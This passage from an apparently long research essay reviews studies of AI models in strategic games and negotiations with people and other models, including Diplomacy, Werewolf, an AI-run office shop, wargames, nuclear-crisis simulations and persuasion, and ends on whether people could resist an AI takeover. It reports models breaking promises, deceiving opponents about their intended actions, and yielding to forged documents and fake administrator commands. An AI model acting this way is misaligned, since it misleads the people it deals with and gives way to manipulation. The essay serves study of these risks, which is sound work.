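People also have habits that a model could learn. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) cites experiments in which people playing rock-paper-scissors tended to repeat a move after winning and switch after losing. An opponent who knew this could often guess their next move.

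### Do people take advantage of machines that cooperate?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to be kind and feel free to take advantage. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to separate these explanations. Participants played a game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agents were not language models, but their moves imitated those of people in the same games. In the first experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human.

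The clearest test was the Trust game. The first player can either end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so exploiting that trust earned the second player an extra 60 cents.

These are the shares of people who cooperated in the main experiments:

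| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. Among second players, 83% expected an AI to trust them and 79% expected a person to, but they were much less likely to return the AI's trust than a person's. First players, who could gain only if the other player cooperated, trusted the AI as often as they trusted a person.

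The Stag Hunt results show that people weren't simply trying to beat the machine. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points to the cooperator's zero, but would have earned 100 by cooperating. The difference between 86% and 80% could easily be chance.

In the Reciprocity game, the second player could take a risk purely to benefit the first. The first player then decided whether to share the gains equally or keep everything. Most people kept everything when the kind partner was an AI, and they reported less guilt than people who did the same to a person.

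Only the people adapted in these experiments. They changed their choices according to what they thought they were playing against, and the AI had no later round in which to respond. Repetition might help a machine that can retaliate, but earlier work cited by Karpus and colleagues suggests that what people are told about their opponent still matters. In repeated games, algorithms could learn to get people to cooperate when those people thought they were playing a human, but cooperation collapsed when people knew they were playing a machine.

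In repeat experiments where the AI earned money for an institution, people still took advantage of it in the Trust game, but the result for Chicken was less clear. A follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that people exploit cooperative algorithms in some countries but not others.

In a later experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative in two-player games when ChatGPT took over the other player's decisions. Karpus and colleagues did not find a fall in trust, so people who play against a chatbot may both trust it less and feel freer to take advantage of it. This fits with the Osaka students offering less to GPT-5.4 than to each other, and the Diplomacy players lying more to Cicero than to other people.

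#### What do people expect of a language model?

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) asked 72 students to play a guessing game. Each of three players picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50, so a good guess is well below that. If the others reason the same way, the best guess is lower still, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero.

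When the students went from playing against other students to playing against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, their average choice fell from 29 to 23, and the share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the eleven students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize.

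Both models had chosen 50. Any lower number would have beaten them, so overestimating them did not hurt the students. If a student chose 23, the average was 41 and the target was two thirds of that, or about 27. If a student chose zero, the target was about 22, which was still closer to zero than to 50.

The drop from 29 to 23 is not very reliable, because everyone played the other students first and may have understood the game better by the time they played the models. In one of the four sessions, the students played the human version of this game before any other version. Without that session, the difference shrank to about 4 points and could have been due to chance.

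Only the people changed tactics in this experiment, and they did so because of the models' reputation. They received no results until the end, so they could not learn that the models were easier to beat than they thought. In the next case, people had months to learn how well the models played.

### A shop with persistent customers

In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, supplied the goods and the physical labour. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

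The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers talked it into discount codes and price cuts. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Even without pressure, it priced some goods below cost because it made offers before checking its costs.

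One employee questioned why the shop offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that costs the shop $3.00 and sells for $3.75 would bring in about $2.81, a loss of 19 cents. The agent called the employee's point excellent and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The model adapted during play, but usually to its own disadvantage. Its discounts fit the definition of adaptation, since customers' messages changed its prices. It also made some useful changes, such as a service for pre-orders that an employee had suggested. But it lacked a way to retain lessons. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it relied on notes, and Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase. The company also suspected that training Claude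 to be a helpful assistant had made it too quick to grant requests.

GPT-4 was too unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma, but the shop agent was too lenient. A customer who had gotten one bad deal out of the agent could come back for another and faced no penalty if the attempt failed, whereas a Diplomacy player whose lie fails may lose an ally.

#### What Anthropic changed

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and had better instructions, better web search and a system for tracking customers and orders. The inventory now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and customers could pay before the agent ordered their goods. Anthropic also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. Anthropic counts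 this among the changes that helped most.

Another change was to add a second agent that acted as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund costs the shop more than a discount, so fewer discounts did not necessarily mean less money given away. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

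Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Most of the adaptation came from the developers, who found the agent's weaknesses and rebuilt it to address them. They did not train a model specially for the shop. They kept changing the setup, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

The customers, who were Anthropic staff, grew tired of asking for deals, which probably explains some of the fall in discounts, and they tried other tricks instead. One employee falsely claimed to have a whole department's support in a vote on the chief executive's name, and the agent ended up announcing that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. Another proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee, who happened to know the law, told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. They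 then dropped the plan.

#### Journalists try both versions

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the shop for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who ran the test, described it in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it to run a free-for-all. Another cited a company rule that did not exist, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a games console and a live fish and gave them away, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

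After a week the newsroom switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter behind the earlier giveaway returned with forged company documents that appeared to limit the chief executive's powers. The chief executive discussed them with the shop agent and accepted them, and everything was free again.

The agents' resistance wore down as the journalists adapted. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model may have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled the limited amount of text it can take in at once. If so, a long campaign would work better than a single clever message, and a test with a few short conversations would miss the weakness.

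The number of people trying to exploit the agent may also explain a lot. Suppose a trick has a 1% chance of working on each independent try. If 70 people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. If each tries ten times, it is over 99.9%. One person's success could also benefit everyone, because the agent set prices for the whole shop.

The second version may have been better than the first despite the newsroom test's results, because the journalists had already practiced manipulating the first version for a week and knew what kinds of story had worked. A fairer comparison would be to give each version to a separate group of newcomers and record how many attempts they needed.

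## Does success against other models carry over to people?

Much of the evidence about recent models comes from games in which models play every side, because tests like the newsroom's shop take weeks and need dozens of willing people. This evidence carries over to people only in part. When researchers tested the same agents against both models and people, the agents usually did worse against people. Nobody seems to have checked whether a whole ranking of models would keep its order against people.

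### Why researchers have models play each other

Researchers test models against other models mainly because it costs less than testing them against people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tested each model in 20 full games for between $15 and $250. Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 games with Cicero had 69 human seats at $70 or more each, or at least $4,800 in total. Researchers can also repeat games between models enough times that luck has little effect on the results. GRAIL's 67% win rate with human opponents, over 15 games, has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Over 1,000 games, the margin would be about 3 points.

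*PieArena* (2026), which ranks agents on negotiation cases from business schools, gives another reason. Games against other models get harder as the models improve, so they don't become too easy the way a fixed set of questions does.

Playing more games against other models reduces the error that comes from luck, but not any error that comes from using those models in place of people.

### Diplomacy against six copies of one model

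Cicero needed a special planner and a large collection of human games, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* lets general-purpose models play without special training. A program describes the board in text, listing each unit's nearby enemies, the closest supply centres it could take and its legal moves. Each turn, the models exchange messages for three rounds. They record what they agreed in a private diary, rate every other player from enemy to ally, and write their orders. If a model's answer is unusable, the program asks again and, if that fails, keeps the unit where it is.

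To compare models, the researchers had each one play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, in 20 games that ended by 1925. They scored each game with

score = last year alive + supply centres + years left after a win

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres scores 25 + 10 = 35. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centres gets the full 25 for survival and scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

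Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 came first among twelve models with 41.2, just ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Gemma-3, with 12 billion parameters, came last with 29.4. But a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 38.1, higher than a Qwen model with 235 billion, which scored 35.4.

The game's software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. At that rate, a player with ten units would waste about one order every turn.

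Passive opponents probably raised the scores. Smaller models often leave more than half of their units in place. When the researchers gave Devstral-Small more aggressive instructions, including a warning that holding still wins nothing, it won 9 of 10 games as France instead of 3. Constant attack works against neighbours who stand still, but people fight back and may combine against a player who is growing.

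### Did talking cost o3 its lead?

With messages allowed, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, a gap that luck could easily produce (p = 0.79). Without messages, it won by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The models usually rate a player lower as its army grows, but o3's neighbours still rated it well when its army was large. The researchers suggest that these good relations slowed o3 down because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies, whereas without messages it had no agreements to respect.

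Kimi-K2 may also have gained more from talking because its threats worked. In one game against Devstral-Small, it played France and threatened war unless Italy pulled its armies back. Italy fully complied, but France invaded in 1908 anyway. A person might have given way too, but would probably also have looked for allies against France.

The evidence that talking made any difference is weak, though. Judging by the p-values, the gap between the two models has a standard error of about 1.3 points without messages and 2.4 with them. The lead was 2.45 points smaller with messages, and the standard error of that change is about √(1.3² + 2.4²), or 2.7. Even if talking had no effect, a change this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. o3's lead was clear without messages partly because results varied less in those games.

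Kimi-K2 behaved very differently towards a stronger opponent. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia had eliminated it by 1905. The researchers take this as a sign that the model judges its opponents' strength. Two games with different countries and positions can't establish that, but they show that a model's style against one opponent may not appear against another.

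A GPT-4o judge also checked whether four models kept their promises. The share they broke ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Some broken promises may be mistakes, because the models broke most of their promises to support another unit, a type of order they often get wrong. Kimi-K2 still scored well against Devstral-Small, but people might have stopped allying with it.

One tactic in the paper, a fake administrator's command that the reader must obey, could work only on models. A human player would probably be puzzled by it. In a separate test, Mistral-Small played every power except Turkey. All of them treated Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to improve its relations with them. The fake command succeeded in 31% of attempts and lying in 11%, while appeals to reason and fairness rarely worked.

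### Negotiation tournaments between models

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger contest. People from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan, wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. The organisers then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents.

Jared Curhan, one of the organisers of a negotiation contest between AI agents, told a Program on Negotiation summit that they measured how much of the available value an agent claimed, how much value the two sides created together, and how satisfied the other side was. The contest was inspired by the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament between programs playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Early results suggested that "nice" strategies did surprisingly well, as they had for Axelrod. But the other side was always an agent, so its satisfaction may not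 match a person's.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, had six models, all now old, play 1,737 rounds of a simpler game. An item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The seller won a round if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below. Sellers told to be competitive or cunning won about 65% of their rounds, while those told to be cooperative or altruistic won about 15%.

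These results are compatible. Price was the only issue in this game, so a generous seller earned less. The MIT contest also included negotiations in which both sides could gain, and an agent may do better in those by finding out what the other side wants.

Competitive tactics have partly carried over to people. In the experiments by Herold and colleagues, a competitive model buyer got better terms from human suppliers, but the suppliers were less eager to deal with it again. A tournament score that counts each negotiation separately does not measure that effect.

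Some winning tactics exploited weaknesses that people may not share. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas (2025) recounts how he won the MIT prize for the most value claimed. He found that asking the other agent to repeat its offers, or slowly proposing worse terms, often exposed its limits. Pungas is chief technology officer of Pactum, which sells negotiation software, so he has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of plain language models. However, Wall Street Journal reporters found similar weaknesses in the shop agent.

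A person would probably notice that the terms kept getting worse, but people can use the same trick on a model. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how people could exploit models than of how models would do against people.

### Werewolf rankings

In 2025, Foaster ranked models at a six-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, a seer and a witch. Each pair of models played ten matches. Foaster gave each model separate Elo ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. Elo is a chess rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts the odds of winning.

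GPT-5 had the highest werewolf rating, 1508, followed by Grok 4 Fast with 1242 and six other models with between 1103 and 1172. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 266 points multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(266/400), or about 4.6. Against villagers who would beat Grok 4 Fast half the time, GPT-5 would therefore win about 82% of its games as a werewolf. With only ten matches per pair, these ratings are rough.

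Foaster's transcripts show why a werewolf's record depends on which models play the villagers. In one game, the real seer exposed Grok 4 as a werewolf. Grok 4 replied that it was the seer and that its accuser was the werewolf, and the last undecided villager, played by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120b, believed it. In another game, villagers played by Qwen3 noticed that Grok 4 and its partner always voted for and defended each other, and eliminated both. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a game against GPT-5 villagers after mentioning whom the werewolves had attacked in the night, which an innocent player could not have known.

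People could also use some of these clues. Wu and colleagues' human players grew suspicious of werewolves that all voted for the same player, much the same mistake Grok 4 made. So a model that beats careful model villagers at least avoids some mistakes that people notice. Beating careless villagers is much weaker evidence of this.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform, have since added Werewolf to their Game Arena, where models compete at several games. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every Game Arena ranking, including the one for Werewolf. When Game Arena opened with chess, Google promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. That many matches would make a ranking depend much less on luck than Foaster's does,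 but no people play in Game Arena either. Both rankings also predate the newest models.

### Replacing the model opponent with a person

A tactic that works against a model may fail against a person. In a bargaining game over a bicycle in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini was the buyer and Gemini 1.5 Pro the seller. The buyer offered $350, and the seller came down to $375. The buyer then cut its offer to $340 and still got a deal. Oh and colleagues argue that such a move would have stalled talks with a human seller.

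They did not test this with people, but it seems plausible. The bicycle cost the seller $300, so a seller who cared only about money could still profit at $340. Many people would take the lower offer as an insult or a sign of bad faith, and some would walk away. The buyer's budget for this bicycle was $400, but in its private reasoning it described $375 as above its maximum, so the lower offer may have been a mistake that the seller failed to punish.

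The buyer was not unusual in lowering an offer. One of the people who haggled with ChatGPT over a car did the same, and the model made a concession in response, which may be unusual for a seller.

Oh and colleagues also found that most models reached deals more often with models from the same family. Buyers' scores depended on the opponent too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored almost the same as buyers against a mix of five models (1.25 and 1.24, on a scale with a maximum of about 3). Against Gemini 1.5 Pro alone, GPT-4o mini scored 1.60 and GPT-4o scored 1.08. Since a different model opponent can separate two buyers with nearly equal scores, a human opponent may change rankings too.

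Some agents described earlier faced both kinds of opponent:

| Agent and measure | Games with programs only | Games with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero, average score | 32% | 25.8% |
| GRAIL, wins for Good | 75% | 67% |
| o4-mini in Avalon, wins for Good | 40% | 27% |
| Wu and colleagues' werewolves, wins | 78% to 81% | 63% to 65% |

Every agent did worse with people than with other models, but the sizes of the drops are unreliable because other conditions also changed, such as the instructions to the liars in Avalon. GRAIL still did better than o4-mini.

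Other findings are mixed. DORA, trained only against itself, did badly with people. Wu and colleagues' werewolves fooled agents more successfully than they fooled people, and GRAIL was less confident about human liars than about model ones. But MaKTO, which learned from human games before practising against models, was competitive with human experts. Practice against models may therefore carry over better when an agent has first learned how people play.

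#### The closest thing to a direct comparison

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, ran eight-player Werewolf games with models in every seat. They assigned the models to roles in six ways and played 20 games with each arrangement. They then compared two of these arrangements with games in which one person joined seven models, playing ten such games for each arrangement.

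| The person's side | Werewolf wins, models only | Werewolf wins, one person and seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Werewolves | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The werewolves won more often in the second arrangement both with and without a person, and He and colleagues call the results directionally consistent. This only weakly supports using models in place of people. The person was a villager in one arrangement and a werewolf in the other, so the higher win rate in the games with a person could come from the arrangement or from the person's role. Seven of the eight players in those games were also models.

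In both cases, the werewolves did better with a person in the game, by 20 and 35 percentage points. If these differences are real, people may be better than models at lying to models and worse at spotting liars. But Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.30 and 0.12, so chance could explain both differences.

#### Has anyone measured the correlation?

None of these studies correlates models' results against each other with their results against people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports a correlation of 0.65 between its scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. This suggests that generally capable models play better, though it leaves more than half of the variation in Diplomacy scores unexplained. It does not show how the models would cope with a human who bluffs or retaliates, because Chatbot Arena voters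 judge answers and do not play against the models.

To measure the correlation directly, people would have to play many of the same models. Repeating the Diplomacy test for all twelve models, with 20 games per model and six people replacing Devstral-Small in each game, would fill 12 × 20 × 6 = 1,440 human seats and cost about $100,000 at $70 a seat. Testing only the best, a middling and the worst model would cost about $25,000 and would at least show whether large differences between models persist against people.

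## What can these games show about real strategic conflict?

The games are good evidence that a model can plan, bluff and bargain within fixed rules, but weaker evidence about real conflicts, such as disputes between governments or between people and an AI agent whose goals they oppose. Most of what the games leave out would help a model's human opponents, so the results tend to overstate what a model could do against determined opposition. But the games also leave out some of a model's advantages, such as the ability to contact thousands of people at once.

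### What the games leave out

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain why AI systems are hard to test on foreign policy, which Diplomacy imitates. Governments have no fixed list of possible moves. They hide or misrepresent what they want, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had acted differently. They also pursue several aims at once, such as security, trade and staying in office, so people may disagree about whether a policy succeeded.

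Partly for these reasons, researchers often test models on games instead. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluate AI on foreign policy. Seven of them used stand-ins such as Diplomacy and the strategy game Civilization. The count covers only public research, and governments may run secret tests.

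Diplomacy's rules are fixed, so Cicero's planner can work out exactly what each combination of orders would do. A diplomat can't do that, and Pozniak and Sania point out that negotiators can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Fixed rules therefore make a planner like Cicero's look stronger than it would be in a real crisis. They can make general-purpose models, which don't need a list of moves, look weaker than they would be, because the rules forbid things that a model might do better than people, such as searching a rival's software for weaknesses.

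A single score also helps the model. Cicero's developers could train it on huge numbers of practice games because every game ended with a score. Without an agreed score, nobody can tell a program which of its practice negotiations went well. But scored games also simplify the human side, because a Diplomacy player answers to nobody, while a government may have to win over its parliament and ministries before it can act. Real opponents may therefore be slower and more divided than players, and in this respect games understate a model's chances.

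Most of the games took minutes or hours, which gave people little time to learn an agent's habits. Journalists defeated two versions of Anthropic's shop agent in three weeks, so short games probably overstate how well an agent would hold up in a longer conflict. People do get tired in a long conflict, though, which gives the agent an advantage.

A Diplomacy player can get rid of an opponent only by defeating it on the board. Outside the game, someone who suspects that a stranger online is a machine can stop replying, and a company can close the machine's account. Games that lack these options overstate what a model could do in a real conflict, unless the model controls something people need or runs somewhere they can't reach.

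A betrayed Diplomacy player also can't sue or call the police. Real opponents can turn to courts, experts and outside allies. In the shop, one employee who happened to know the law was enough to stop an illegal contract. By leaving out this kind of help, the games overstate the power of an agent acting alone. But if a government or large company uses the agent, the agent has institutional support too, and the games don't show what it could do with that support.

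Finally, Cicero could break a promise in one game and meet the same people in the next with its username hidden. Firms and governments remember betrayals for years, so games overstate what an agent can gain by deceiving people and may understate what it can gain by being reliable. Cicero seems to have broken promises less often than people did, but nobody could reward it for that in a later game. Some agents might also escape their reputations outside games, because software can open a new account more easily than a person can change identity.

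Pozniak and Sania recommend testing narrow tasks, such as spotting signs of escalation or checking the wording of a draft agreement. They would compare people alone, models alone and people working with models. By that standard, the games are useful for testing particular skills, such as noticing an inconsistent story, but not for measuring overall strategic ability.

### Wargames with experts

In a wargame, players take the roles of commanders or officials in an invented crisis. Wargames resemble real conflict more closely than Diplomacy does, because players can take more kinds of action and are less certain of the consequences.

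In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that are now old. The teams advised the American president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where a US carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia boats. They chose from 21 actions over two moves. In the models' version, a single model wrote the discussion for a whole six-person team. The experts and models never played against each other.

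In the second move, a new autonomous weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then randomly chose whether China would try to escalate the crisis or keep the status quo. This random choice makes the game close to the clean test of adaptation described at the start. The experts and all three models changed their actions according to China's stance.

The test was easy, however. The models had to notice a change, but China followed a script, so it could not punish a bad reply, and a team's choices in the first move had no effect on the second.

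The newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 5 of the 21 actions at a rate detectably different from the experts', while GPT-4 differed on 11 and GPT-4o on 12. All three models were less aggressive than the experts in one respect, as they were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the new weapon choose targets. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that models can be more aggressive than experts, depending on the model and the instructions.

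The models were worst at imitating differences between people. When Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the simulated teams made much the same choices and almost never disagreed in their discussions. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) found that changing the leaders' characters did change how often war broke out in a crisis between two invented Central Asian countries, though it warns against trusting the exact frequencies. The results may differ because this study simulated only the leaders, while Lamparth and colleagues simulated teams of advisers. If models do tend to understate the differences between people, a government that rehearsed a crisis against them would be poorly prepared for an unusual opponent.

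### Simulated nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, restored one feature that most of the games lack, a reputation that builds up over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. (The study appeared two months before Pozniak and Sania's cut-off date but is not on their list of direct tests, so their count probably misses other work too.)

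Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, including its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do, from options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides chose their actions at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model about the change. The models remembered recent turns best, but they also remembered major betrayals.

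The models used the reputations they had built. For example, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at the higher levels of conflict it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its choices. Its opponents never learned to adjust for this.

In another game, GPT-5.2 for many turns announced stronger action than it took. On the 19th turn, it announced a nuclear campaign against military targets and chose that action, but an accident turned it into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to follow through, and was unprepared when that behaviour changed. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but its announcement on that turn was true.

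A player who learns an opponent's habit can always be caught if the opponent displayed that habit in order to break it later. People are vulnerable to this too. The journalists who manipulated the shop agent, for example, would have been surprised if it had been pretending to be gullible. So far, the studies with people have tested only agents with fixed habits.

#### Did a deadline change the winner?

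Some of Payne's scenarios had a fixed last turn and others could run for up to 40 turns. Not counting games against copies of itself, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline, mostly because it became much more willing to use nuclear threats and weapons as the deadline approached.

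This would matter a lot for the other games, since Cicero's league games and many of the bargaining tests also had a fixed end. But Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each of these reversals, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would test whether the deadline caused the reversals.

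No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, each gave something up to end the Cuban missile crisis.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games, but the study had no human group, so it can't show whether models are more dangerous than people in a crisis. People may also be reckless in a simulated one. The results do show that a model can stick to a harmful course even after describing its risks. Claude once wrote that it might be underestimating the danger of further escalation, then made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

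*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to nuclear proliferation and arms control. Testing what models choose in a scenario can help governments decide whether to use them as advisers, but finding out how they would fare against human leaders would require human opponents.

### Persuading people outside a game

The strongest recent evidence about models competing with skilled people comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

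In three of the four experiments, the persuader tried to convince someone of a position on a British policy issue. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research.

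| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the models' average. Among people who disagreed at the start, 48% ended up supporting the position after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

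#### Could the debaters catch up?

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the model that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The Diplomacy and Werewolf players received far less help.

The debaters adapted by writing longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance, and the models stayed about four points ahead.

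The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. This agrees with the weak lie detection in the Diplomacy and Werewolf studies, though nobody had warned the listeners in this study to expect lies.

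#### Real money, and what lasted

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers had to type, so the result doesn't show how they would compare in a doorstep conversation.

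When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model might sustain its effect by talking to people repeatedly, but the researchers didn't test this.

In the persuasion study, the persuaders competed with each other and not with their listeners, much as Cicero and a human player do when both try to win over the same neighbour. The listeners lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy and at most a pound by giving to charity. They were persuaded more by the models than by people, whereas Diplomacy players adopted other people's suggestions about twice as often as Cicero's. This may be because the models in the persuasion study were much stronger than Cicero's, or because the Diplomacy players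 knew a machine was playing and could lose territory by trusting it. An experiment that told some listeners they were talking to a model, and gave them something to lose, would help to separate these explanations.

### The case that people would cope

Some researchers think people would be able to resist an AI system that opposed them. Such a system would face people who learn its weaknesses, join forces, change the rules and use AI themselves, and the games allow little of this.

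Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make the best-known version of the last point. They accept that AI systems will surpass individual people in many fields, but they distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a game of chess, from long-term goals that require planning over years and among many people. They argue that an AI with long-term goals would probably have no great advantage over people helped by short-term AI systems.

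The main argument that greater intelligence would help little with long-term strategy is that the world becomes unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods both do little better than the historical average. If long-term strategy works the same way, a planner far cleverer than people would soon reach a point where its extra ability no longer helps.

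They also argue that long-term skill is hard to train. In chess, a program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. A program rewarded only at the end of a long plan also rarely gets a useful signal. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 0.6%.

Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, where chief executives of large companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors averaged 1.2. They argue that companies would choose leaders with much higher scores if quick information processing were the key to long-term leadership. This is weak evidence about machines because it compares people within a narrow range of ability. Executives of larger companies also scored higher than those of smaller ones.

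Cicero supports part of their argument and weakens the comfort in it. It planned only the current turn, while people can plan whole campaigns, and it still beat most of them. So long-term planning may indeed matter less than it seems, but a machine may not need it to win. (Barak and Edelman would presumably count winning at Diplomacy as a short-term goal.)

The time horizon beyond which machines lose their advantage may also change. Dan Schwarz says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI systems are at least competitive with teams of human forecasters, though he runs the forecasting company FutureSearch and has a commercial interest in the claim. Even if he is right, success at forecasts that tournaments can score within months is weak evidence of skill at strategy over decades.

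#### Capability and power

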